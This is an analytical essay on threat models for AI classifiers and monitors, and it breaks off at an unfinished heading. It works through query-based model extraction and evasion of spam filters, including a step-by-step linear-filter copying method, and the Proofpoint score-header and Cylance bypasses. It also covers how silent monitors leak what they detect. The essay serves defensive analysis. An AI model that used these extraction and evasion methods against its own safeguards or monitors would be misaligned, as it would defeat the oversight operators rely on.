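# Threat Models for AI Classifiers and Monitors: May Attackers Be Assumed to Lack Access?

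## What security engineers assume about attackers, and why classifiers are a harder case

An AI classifier is a program, often itself a trained model, that labels an input to an AI system or an output from it as allowed or forbidden. Companies that offer chatbots run classifiers on what users type and what the main model writes, so that someone who asks for a nerve gas recipe gets a refusal. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a well-known example. A monitor has the broader task of watching the behaviour of users, or of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), and reporting what looks suspicious, either immediately or afterwards. Classifiers and monitors are both safeguards, a term for any measure that stops or detects misuse of an AI system.

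Nobody can judge a safeguard without first saying whom it should stop, so security engineers write a threat model that states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and can do, and what resources they have. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, stress that a good threat model also states which threats the system does not protect against, because engineers do not know how to build perfect systems and cannot write one specification of "secure" that fits every setting. Anyone who thinks of a new attack should be able to look up whether the designers meant to stop it.

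Much of a threat model concerns what the attacker can access. An attacker with white-box access sees the system's internals. For a trained model, these are mainly its weights, the learned numbers (often billions) that determine its answers. An attacker with black-box access sees only the answers, while one with grey-box access also sees some of the internals, such as the score behind a refusal. A query is an input sent to see how the system responds.

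### Recall and false positives

Two figures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of forbidden messages that it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Suppose users send a chatbot 100,000 messages in a day, and 100 of them are forbidden. If the classifier flags 90 of the forbidden messages and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. Only about one in twelve of the 1,089 flags is correct.

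Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a message counts as forbidden. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 5%, the same service would block almost 5,000 harmless messages a day, so a company cannot keep lowering the threshold until no forbidden message gets through.

Recall also depends on who writes the messages. Engineers measure it on a fixed collection of forbidden messages, but an attacker can write different ones. If every rewording had an independent 10% chance of slipping past, an attacker who tried ten would have a 65% chance of at least one success. With 99% recall, a hundred rewordings would give nearly the same chance, 63%. Real rewordings are not independent. The attacker will succeed less often than these figures suggest if the classifier recognises a topic in any phrasing,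 and more often if the attacker learns from each refusal. In either case, a recall figure means little without the number of tries the attacker gets.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The habit of assuming a strong attacker comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military field cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third concerned the key, a small piece of information, such as a word or number, that two correspondents share and an outsider needs to read their messages. The correspondents had to be able to remember it without written notes and change it at will.

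Kerckhoffs had practical reasons for wanting a system that did not depend on a "secret", by which he meant the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, but not the key. An army that relies on hiding such things can give them only to its commanders-in-chief. If every column and outpost has a set, the enemy may capture one in any skirmish, even if no clerk is corrupt. Kerckhoffs cited a case from the Peninsular War, in which a Spaniard stole the cipher of Marshal Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

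Kerckhoffs disagreed with some of his contemporaries, who argued that a cipher only had to hold out for the three or four hours that orders in the field matter, especially if the correspondents could change the key. Some messages stay sensitive for more than a day, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every later message under the same key. Kerckhoffs thought a changeable key was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage because nobody should count on the key being changed in the confusion of a long campaign.

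Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the requirement to a maxim, which Hall and colleagues quote: "The enemy knows the system being used."

Designers should work as if the enemy already had the machine, whether or not the enemy does. Neither Kerckhoffs nor Shannon told them to publish their designs, though people often take the principle to mean that. An army may keep its cipher machine locked up, as long as the designers don't count the lock as part of the cipher's strength. Hall and colleagues, who favour openness, concede that hiding a well-built system can make an attack harder, since the attacker must first find out how it works. They object to hiding as the main protection. They also argue from experience that closed systems tend to end up weaker, because fewer people look for the mistakes.

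A stronger rule does exist, and it may be the source of the confusion. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out design principles that security courses still teach. One of them, open design, begins "The design should not be secret", as reproduced in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Friday Star Wars* (2005). Under this principle, protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a mechanism. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and a sceptical user can check it too. The purpose of openness here is review, so a company that let competent outsiders examine a classifier under a confidentiality agreement would get a good part of that benefit without publishing anything.

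The same list includes a less famous principle, the work factor, under which designers should compare the resources needed to get round a mechanism with those of a likely attacker. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) illustrates this with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs. It makes little sense to design puzzles too hard for a machine when an attacker can cheaply pay people to solve them. The classical principles therefore allow designers to assume that an attacker has limited resources, provided they have worked out what those resources are.

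### What engineers usually assume

Security engineers tend to assume that an attacker has a copy of the system, can query it automatically, and does not care about being detected. These assumptions developed around ciphers, packaged software and firewalls (programs that decide which network traffic may enter), where there are good reasons for them.

Anyone can buy packaged software, so the attacker has a copy by default. Swire (2001), in the draft *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which are booby-trapped to freeze the program permanently. A hacker who needs their only copy would be foolish to try, but one with many copies can work through all twelve. Where nobody sells copies, an insider may still leak one, or someone who owns a device on which a model runs may extract it, as Papernot points out. Assuming that attackers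 have access also spares the defender from having to estimate how well the secret has been kept so far.

Hackers automate their attacks because each attempt costs so little. Assaulting a walled city took an army, and people died doing it, whereas a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times from anywhere in the world for almost no money. Swire cites a US military report from around 2001 of more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. At that rate, a trap that works only the first ten times offers little protection.

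Defenders can seldom do much after detecting an attack. The attacker may have hijacked the computer it comes from, so striking back risks harming an innocent owner. Attackers work from home, perhaps abroad, and Swire remarks that many of them hack for recreation. Engineers therefore don't count on deterrence, and judge a defense by whether it would withstand an attack.

An attacker who has a copy of the classifier also gets the other two advantages, since anyone running it on their own machine can query it a million times without being seen. A user of a chatbot on a company's servers has no copy, but may still send queries by script, and may or may not fear losing an account or hearing from the police. For AI models that run on a company's servers, each of the three conventions therefore needs its own justification.

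### Where the analogy with ciphers breaks down

A cipher consists of a method, which the enemy may know, and a key, which must stay secret. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. People can use different keys at different times and places, so a lost key does only local damage. And if a machine generates the key at random, the defender can calculate how much work it would take to guess it. A key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so an attacker who tries them one by one will need about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average. For 128 digits, that is roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

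A classifier has no small key. If a company published the architecture and the training method and hid only the weights, the billions of numbers in them would not give the protection that a long key gives a cipher, because the attacker does not have to recover them. The attacker only has to find one forbidden message that the classifier labels as allowed, and such messages exist unless recall is perfect. The defender wants to hide where these mistakes are, but that information is spread through all the weights, and no formula gives the number of tries needed to find a mistake.

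Cryptographers also design ciphers so that an attacker who collects a great many encrypted messages still learns practically nothing about the key. A classifier, by contrast, has to respond to be useful, and every response reveals which side of the decision boundary a message fell on. If the attacker also sees a score, it reveals how close the message was to the boundary.

Papernot describes how attackers use such answers. They send carefully chosen queries to the hidden model, record its predictions, and use the record to train a surrogate, their own stand-in model. They have white-box access to the surrogate, so they can search it for inputs that it gets wrong and then send those inputs to the real target. This often succeeds because of transfer: different models share a large part of their errors, so an attack found on one tends to work on another. Papernot concluded that keeping the design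 secret gains the defender rather little.

That verdict, from 2018, needs some care. Papernot observed that researchers had largely stopped considering the resources an attacker needs, most likely because so much of the work concerned image classifiers, where anyone can alter an input instantly and however they like. He expected each attack to take more resources in fields such as intrusion detection, where defenders keep changing what they look for. A company that charges for queries, monitors them and closes accounts also makes attacks harder or more expensive. The mechanism is real, but the resources it requires vary greatly between settings.

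Replacement is the remaining difficulty. Two correspondents can switch to a new key in seconds. To replace a classifier, a company has to collect examples, train the new version and measure its recall and false positives again before it dares to release it. Even then the attacker's old work may keep much of its value. If unrelated models share many of their errors, a classifier and its successor, trained on mostly the same data, probably share more. Kerckhoffs doubted that armies would change their keys often enough, and a key is the easy case. (One monitor published in 2026 restores the classical division, in that only a key has to stay secret. Most classifiers and monitors have nothing of the sort.)

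### When hiding helps

The argument so far has been against secrecy. The best general case for it came from Swire, who developed his draft into an article in 2004. He began with two conflicting slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from encryption experts and "loose lips sink ships" from soldiers. Both groups presumably understand their own work. In Swire (2004), *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list of security specialists, he asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond ciphers.

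His answer, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, starts from two effects of revealing how a defence works. Disclosure may help attackers, by pointing out a weakness that they would have missed. It may also help defenders, who learn of the problem and how to fix it. The combinations give four situations:

| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
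|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

An army belongs in the military cell because it knows who its own people are and can order them to improve a defence, so it gains little from public disclosure. The maker of a program with millions of users cannot warn only the friendly ones, and it has no authority to make anyone install the repair.

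How much disclosure helps attackers depends on how much they could find out anyway. Swire analyzes this using the idea of a first-time attack. His example in the 2001 draft is a pit with a sharpened stake at the bottom and leaves on top, which works very well on the first trespasser but badly on the second if the first one got away or shouted. Swire names three things that determine the value of hiding: how often attackers can attack, how much they learn each time, and how easily they can pass it on to other attackers. Hiding takes little effort and works well when attacks are rare, attackers learn little from them, and what they learn is hard to share. Attacks on firewalls, packaged software and encryption are frequent, informative and easy to share, so the slogan about obscurity is sound in those fields.

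A defender can also keep attackers from reusing what they learned in earlier attacks by filling in the pits at night and digging new ones at random. Swire suggested that companies might ship software in many slightly different versions for this reason. He explained keys in the same way, noting that someone who steals Bob's key has made no progress against Alice, because her key is different. On this reading, Kerckhoffs's principle and the soldier's secrecy rest on the same idea, and a key is the easiest known way to make every attack a first attack.

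A classifier that refuses on the spot resembles Swire's hidden pit. Attackers see at once what happened and can try again, and anyone who finds a working jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards forbid) can post it for everyone else. Monitors may be in a better position, because one that reports silently to the company's staff is like a hidden camera, which Swire distinguishes from a pit. A burglar can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists, so the burglar learns little from repeated attempts. Swire concluded that the move from physical to computer security weakens the case for hidden traps but leaves the case for hidden surveillance about as strong as before.

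What a monitor detects stays secret only while the staff do not visibly act on it. Swire recalls the Allies' position in the Second World War after they broke Enigma, the German cipher. The Germans would have worked out that the cipher was broken if the Allies had rerouted every convoy that U-boats were stalking, but ships would have been sunk if they had rerouted none. A company that bans each account its monitor flags faces a milder version of this choice, because each ban gives the user a hint about what the monitor detects. The company can delay its bans or issue them in batches, but must accept some misuse in the meantime.

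One participant on the Full Disclosure mailing list objected that Swire had never proved his principle about first-time attacks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but noted that it ranks its variables only as high or low, without numbers. The second objection matters more for classifiers. Swire's model gives the direction of each factor's effect, but only a test can show whether a given filter will hold for fifty queries or fifty thousand. Later evidence supports Swire's narrower point that disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws that their finders had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed in a limited way. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. However, the study covered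 specific flaws, and a description of how a system works helps an attacker less.

### Enforced and assumed secrecy

All of this presupposes that attackers don't know the secret, and defenders have two different grounds for believing so. Secrecy is enforced when the defender has taken specific steps to keep the information from attackers and can check that the steps work. It is assumed when the defender has merely not published the information and supposes that nobody knows it. A private key on a well-guarded machine, with a procedure for replacing it after a theft, is secret by enforcement. The code dictionaries that Kerckhoffs complained about were secret by assumption once an army had handed them out along a whole front. The internals of a program installed on millions of desktops are also secret by assumption.

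Marking a design document "confidential" does not show whether its secrecy is enforced or only assumed. An engineer can learn more by asking who holds the information, how hard it would be for an outsider to get, whether the defender would notice the loss, and how the defender would respond. Enforcement can fail too, since guards take bribes and insiders leak. But a defender who enforces a secret can at least test the protections. An engineer may reasonably write "the attacker lacks a copy" into a threat model on the strength of such tests, but would be guessing without them.

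Whether a company can assume that attackers lack access to a classifier on its own servers depends on the part of the classifier. The company can keep the weights secret. It can also withhold the scores, which moves the attacker from grey-box to black-box access. It cannot hide the classifier's behaviour from people entitled to use the service, because every refusal reveals some of it. It can only ration the answers by limiting how many queries one person can send, making new accounts expensive to open, and making each suspicious query carry a risk the sender would rather avoid.

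## Email filters: learning a hidden rule by questioning it

A webmail provider runs its spam filter on its own servers, so spammers have no copy of it. But they can open an account with the provider, send messages to it by script and see which ones reach the inbox. If the provider closes the account, they can open another. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much such an attacker can find out about the filter. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker knew the filter perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker sees only the verdict on each message, "spam" or "not spam".

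### What counts as success

The filter describes each message by a list of features, such as whether it contains a particular word. The attacker knows the features, may ask about any combination of them, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The attacker also has an ideal message in mind, the one that would sell the most, and every change to it has a cost because it weakens the sales pitch. If the ideal message has the feature values *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, a changed message *x* costs

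a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Removing the product's name, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words.

The attacker wants the lowest-cost message that the filter allows. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters learnable if some method always finds that message in a number of queries that grows only polynomially (like *n*² or *n*³, not 2ⁿ) with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. They also define an easier goal, which is to find an allowed message whose cost is at most *k* times the minimum. Neither goal requires the attacker to reconstruct the filter.

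Some filters are not learnable. Suppose a filter allows exactly two messages, and the attacker knows only the one that is less useful to them. Every other query returns "spam" until the attacker guesses the second message out of 2ⁿ possibilities. No provider could use such a filter, though, since it would block almost all legitimate mail.

### Copying a linear filter

Many spam filters of the time were linear. A linear filter multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. When the features can take any numerical value, Lowd and Meek's attack works as follows:

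1. Turn the blocked message into the allowed one, changing one feature at a time. At some point the verdict flips, so the last feature changed must have a weight other than zero.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message lies almost exactly on the boundary between spam and not spam, then move it a known distance away.
3. From there, find out how far each of the other features has to shift before the verdict flips. The shorter the shift, the larger the weight.
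4. Go back to the ideal message, pick the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and change only that one until the filter lets the message through.

The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like by spending more queries on precision.

Suppose the filter has 1,000 features, and the attacker wants to know each weight to 20 binary digits, or about one part in a million. Each yes/no answer halves the range of possible values for a weight, so each weight takes about 20 queries and the whole filter about 20,000. Finding the starting point adds at most a thousand or so. No method could copy the filter to that precision with significantly fewer queries, because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information and the attacker needs 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 bits.

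The attack gets much cheaper if the filter also returns its score, meaning the total minus the threshold. A message with every feature at zero then reveals the threshold, and a message with a single feature at one reveals that feature's weight. After 1,001 queries, the attacker knows all 1,000 weights and the threshold. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that this also works for logistic regression, a common linear model that reports a probability *p* instead of a raw total. The model computes

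p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

where *w* is the list of weights and *β* plays the part of the threshold. The attacker calculates ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + β, and so gets one linear equation from each query. With *d* features there are *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

Scores save queries because each one contains more information. A thousand scores of 20 binary digits hold about 20,000 bits. Without scores, the attacker would get one bit per query and need about 20,000 queries to collect as much. If the filter rounded its scores to 100 levels, each would hold less than seven bits and the attacker would need at least 3,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues report that Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that its customers rented out. At that price, the copy would cost only about 50 cents with full scores and $10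 without scores.

The calculation assumes an easy target. The attacker has to know what the features are and be able to set each one to any value, but a real spammer writes words and may not know how the filter turns them into numbers. The filter has to be linear, return the same result for the same query every time, and stay unchanged throughout the attack. It also has to answer all 20,000 queries, even though they are plainly suspicious.

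### What the spam experiments cost

Real spam filters mostly record whether a word is present, so an attacker can't vary a word gradually to find exactly where the verdict flips. Lowd and Meek proved that this makes copying the filter much harder. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

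The attacker starts from the legitimate message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the ideal spam. The attacker undoes the alterations one at a time, keeping each reversal if the filter still allows the message, and also tries to replace two alterations with a single different one. The search stops when neither step works. The attacker then has a good spam message but still knows rather little about the filter.

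Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which their recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and the other used maximum entropy, a close relative of logistic regression. The filters had almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could add or disguise only words from a given list. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

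| Filter | Attacker's word list | Median queries | Most queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 6,472,000 | 23 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 119,000 | 646,000 | 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 656,000 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 10,000 | 95,000 | 12 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 755,000 | 31 |
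| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 9,000 | 78,000 | 12 |

The attacker's message was within 17% of the minimum cost more than half the time, and always within 50%. A shorter word list cut the number of queries by a factor of ten or more and made the message only slightly worse.

The figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker could not begin because it never found a single word that flipped the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer would usually get round this problem by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages. They also noted that they had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and that someone who knew about spam could succeed with far fewer queries.

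Palka (2015) built a phishing email generator that adjusted its rules according to which messages got through, and tested it on a live mail system with several thousand users and on a separately trained filter. Each trial used only 1,600 emails, in four rounds of 400, and by the end all 100 emails in a set reached the inbox. Palka called the approach successful but "very noisy", and better suited to administrators than to attackers.

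### Evading a filter without copying it

Lowd and Meek's attack on continuous features works out all the weights before trying to evade the filter. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) showed that the attacker can often skip this step. It covers a wider family of classifiers, in which either the blocked or the allowed inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The family includes linear filters and anomaly detectors that accept everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour. For these classifiers, the attacker can search directly for an input that gets through and is close to the one they wanted to send, without mapping the boundary, which is generally hard.

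The number of queries this takes depends heavily on which side is convex. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, gives the best results known at the time. If the blocked set is convex, the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. If the allowed set is convex, as with the anomaly detector, the best method needs on the order of the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that would be 10¹⁵ queries, far too many for any attacker to send to a mail server, although theorists call the method efficient because the growth is polynomial.

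Nelson and colleagues also assume that an attacker wants to limit the number of queries, since sending many takes resources and arouses suspicion. Attackers respond by spreading their queries over several webmail accounts or by sending them more slowly. The defender should therefore estimate how many queries an attacker can realistically make. A proof that near-optimal evasion takes more than that would be strong evidence of security, though not complete, because many attackers will settle for a message well short of the best one. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) also assumes that the classifier does not adapt during the attack.

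### What spammers may be assumed to know

Probing a finished filter is only one way to attack it. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, proposed a taxonomy that many later researchers adopted in some form, with three distinctions:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the data on which the classifier trains, while an exploratory attack only probes the finished classifier or analyses it offline.
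- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, while an indiscriminate attacker is happy with any mistake.
- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets forbidden inputs through. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless.

Lowd and Meek's spammer carries out a targeted, exploratory integrity attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a different attack on SpamBayes, a filter that learns from its user's mail. The attacker, who needs to know little more than the user's language, sends emails full of dictionary words. Once the filter has trained on these emails as spam, it starts to block ordinary mail containing the same words, and the user may well switch it off.

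Barreno and colleagues assume, "as a standard security practice", that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They also doubt that hiding the training data helps much, since attackers usually have some prior knowledge of it. An attacker who has no idea what kind of boundary the classifier draws may have to probe the whole space of inputs. Knowing the algorithm may reduce that to a few well-chosen queries.

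Huang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs's principle more selectively. They advise designers to assume that the algorithm is public, to be wary of relying on secret features, and to allow more secrecy for the training data, which often has other protections. They warn that it may be too pessimistic to assume an attacker who knows all three, and who could therefore reconstruct the classifier exactly. Their approach seems a better starting point for a hosted classifier than assuming that all three are public or that all three are secret, but designers still have to show why each remaining secret would stay secret.

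### From linear filters to neural networks

Tramèr and colleagues tested extraction on commercial services in 2016, attacking models in their own accounts. They copied two logistic regressions on Amazon's service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. Copying two decision trees on BigML, a smaller service, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

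Neural networks were harder to copy. A network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, about five per parameter, before the copy agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker solves them by gradual adjustment and may get stuck on a solution that fits only approximately. When the researchers returned only the label, without the scores, extracting neural networks and multiclass regressions took up to 100 times as many queries.

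A modern classifier can have a billion parameters. At five queries per parameter, copying it would take five billion queries, or about 16 years at Amazon's speed of a tenth of a second per query. That figure is very rough because it extrapolates a result for tiny networks by a factor of several hundred thousand. Copying is also harder because an attacker who types text cannot set the network's internal features directly and the network's decision boundary is not convex, so the guarantees of the 2010 work no longer apply.

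However, an attacker seldom needs an exact copy. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues closely approximated a face recognition model with 412,160 parameters using 41,216 queries, or one query for every ten parameters. That model was a large regression, not a deep network, and it returned scores for 40 people at once. A rougher copy may be enough to find attacks that also work on the original. Large neural classifiers are thus much harder to copy than spam filters, but how hard they are to copy is only weak evidence of how hard they are to evade.

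### Proofpoint's scores

In 2019, researchers trained a surrogate of a commercial email filter on the spam scores it exposed. Proofpoint sells email protection to companies, and its software wrote these scores into message headers, the technical lines that most people never see. In *42*, a talk at the security conference DerbyCon, Landers and Pearce (2019) of the consultancy Silent Break Security presented work on how attackers can use machine learning. According to *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019), the code they released with the talk collects scored emails and trains a "copy-cat model" on them.

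The scores were meant for Proofpoint's customers, but outsiders could get them by emailing an address that did not exist. According to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), if a customer had not set the product to check recipients, it passed such a message to the customer's mail server. That server returned a bounce message that included the headers, so the sender could learn the score of any text they chose.

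PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a case record based on a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, describes what the researchers did next. They picked one score, "mlxlogscore", that seemed to track the others and generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They trained a small neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then searched the network for the words that most affected its predictions. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. The researchers used these results to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real system.

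A score with 999 possible values can carry almost ten bits, compared with one bit for a verdict. The researchers also learned something from every email they collected about the weights of its words, so they did not have to find the boundary by trial and error.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's database of software flaws, confirms that attackers could build a copy from the header scores and use it to write emails with preferable scores. It lists versions of the product up to 8 September 2019 as affected. Proofpoint accepted that the flaw existed but rated it 3.7 out of 10, or "Low". It made several objections:

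- The copied score was an interim value in an older spam engine, and the product did not use it directly to block spam or at all to detect viruses.
- Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes.
- Most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient.

Proofpoint has a fair point that improving one interim score doesn't guarantee that a message reaches the inbox of a customer with both engines, although AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the live system as bypassed. The five-minute updates are less reassuring, because new rules help only if they change the weights of the words the attacker is using. Lowd and Meek had already asked, without answering, whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would still work tomorrow. Scoring each recipient separately looks like the best of these defenses. Much like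 different keys in Swire's account, it means that an attacker who has studied one mailbox has learned less about the next.

Proofpoint advised customers to turn on the recipient check, which stopped the bounce messages. It also said they could remove the score header, which had exposed detailed scores to outsiders, without making the product less effective.

### The price of a copy

The number of queries needed to copy a filter is at least the number of bits the attacker needs divided by the number of bits in each answer. A defender can limit both the information in each answer and the number of answers. The obvious step is to withhold scores, which Tramèr and colleagues found can increase the number of queries needed by a factor of up to 100, though they still considered attacks using labels alone potentially dangerous.

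Limiting the number of answers per user works only if the defender can tell users apart. At 100 queries per account per day, one account would need 200 days to make the 20,000 queries in the linear example, but 200 accounts could make them in a day. The limit therefore does little if accounts are easy to get. Barreno and colleagues suggested looking for the probing itself, because a sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary may mean that someone is mapping it. They expected this to catch naive attackers and start an arms race with the rest.

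A defender who sets such a limit should base it on the number of messages an attacker needs to evade the filter, which may be far smaller than the number needed to copy it. A cap of 10,000 messages would have stopped anyone from copying the linear filter from its verdicts alone, but it would not have stopped Palka's generator, which needed only 1,600.

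## Cylance and Apple's NeuralHash: detectors taken from users' own devices

A limit on queries cannot protect a detector that runs on the attacker's computer. Antivirus companies accept this because their products have to check files where customers open them. Apple accepted it in 2021, when it planned to search iPhones for child sexual abuse images, because it wanted outsiders to be able to check what the software did.

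### Cylance

CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product from BlackBerry Cylance, used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. Older antivirus software looks for signatures, pieces of code known from particular malware, and the vendor has to keep issuing new ones. Cylance instead trained a model on about a billion malicious and harmless files so that it would also recognise malware nobody had seen before, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The company retrained the model only about every six months. Customers liked having fewer updates, but an attacker who found a weakness could expect to use it for longer.

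Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, bought a copy of Cylance's program and reverse-engineered it. Their *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains that the program's log showed a score for every file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most harmless. Cylance had obfuscated the code and encrypted the model. But the program had to decrypt the model to use it, so the key was also on the customer's machine, and encryption couldn't protect the model from the customer.

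The researchers first wrote a small program that called Cylance's own scoring code, which let them score any file offline without decrypting anything. One test file had received −852 in the log, and their program gave it −0.852764, the same result on a scale from −1 to 1. Later they also read the model's internals. The model represented each file by 7,000 features, combined these into 256 numbers and then into another 256, and calculated a single score from those.

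Most of the features were hard to change without breaking the program, but some of them recorded content that anyone could add to a file without affecting what it did. The model gave so much weight to some of this content, which was typical of legitimate software, that it cancelled out the signs of malice. Skylight could therefore add the same content to every malicious file.

The reported success rates differ. Skylight tried the alteration on 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice reported that about 84% of them passed, while Skylight Cyber gives 88.54%, or 340 files, for a stronger version of the alteration. All ten programs on a list of the most common malware passed too. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, reported in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that Cylance's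 internal tests found a success rate of only 50%. The notice describes the attacker's effort as low in either case. An attacker with a copy can test files in advance and use only those that pass, so the failures barely hinder the attacker.

BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. However, Skylight had also run altered files on machines with the product switched on, and nothing else in it had stopped them. BlackBerry made three changes:

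- It added checks for tampered features.
- It adjusted the model to detect when some features had disproportionate weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

Cylance first fixed the scoring on its own servers. On 21 July, three days after the disclosure, it began to patch customers' machines automatically.

Ashkenazy had expected a slower repair. He told Vice that the bias was there because Cylance had been getting false positives on some legitimate programs, and that retraining might bring the false positives back. Ryan Permeh, the company's chief scientist, thought a fix would not take long, and the quick patch supports him on this particular trick. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. It inferred this from neural networks in other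 fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether files are harder to manipulate.

BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports a later test by SE Labs, an independent testing company that BlackBerry asked to check the fix. SE Labs altered common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others, and the updated product caught every variant. BlackBerry doesn't say whether SE Labs reverse-engineered the new model, which is how Skylight found the original weakness. Skylight reported on 7 September that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the enterprise edition.

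### What Apple planned

A cryptographic hash function turns a file into a short string of digits that changes completely if the file is altered even slightly. A perceptual hash function instead gives the same or similar hashes to images that look alike to a person, even after resizing or compression. A company can therefore recognise known images from a list of their hashes without keeping the images themselves. Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit hash. It is used to detect copies of pictures on the list, and does not judge whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse.

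Apple (2021) set out the planned system in a threat model review. It had four layers:

1. The iPhone computes the NeuralHash of each photo on its way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage, and compares it with an encrypted list of hashes from child safety organisations. The phone attaches the encrypted result to the photo, along with a low-resolution version, and cannot tell whether there was a match.
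2. Apple's servers can decrypt the matching results only once an account has passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. Before that, Apple cannot even count them.
3. A second perceptual hash function, which runs only on the servers, checks the low-resolution versions.
4. Human reviewers look at what remains. If they confirm that the images show abuse, they disable the account and report the user to a child safety organisation.

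Cryptography enforced the first two layers. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* names two techniques: private set intersection, which finds matches without revealing anything about the other photos, and threshold secret sharing, which keeps the results unreadable until there are enough matches. Both remain secure even when everyone knows how they work, as Kerckhoffs required.

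Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million ordinary photos and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed one false match per million photos and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. If errors are independent and a library produces *λ* false matches on average, the chance of 30 or more is roughly

λ³⁰ e^−λ / 30!

For a library of a million photos, *λ* is 1 and the chance is about 10⁻³³. It would take around six million photos to raise the chance to one in a trillion. This margin protects people against accidents, but the calculation doesn't cover someone who produces 30 false matches on purpose.

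### The extraction and Apple's reply

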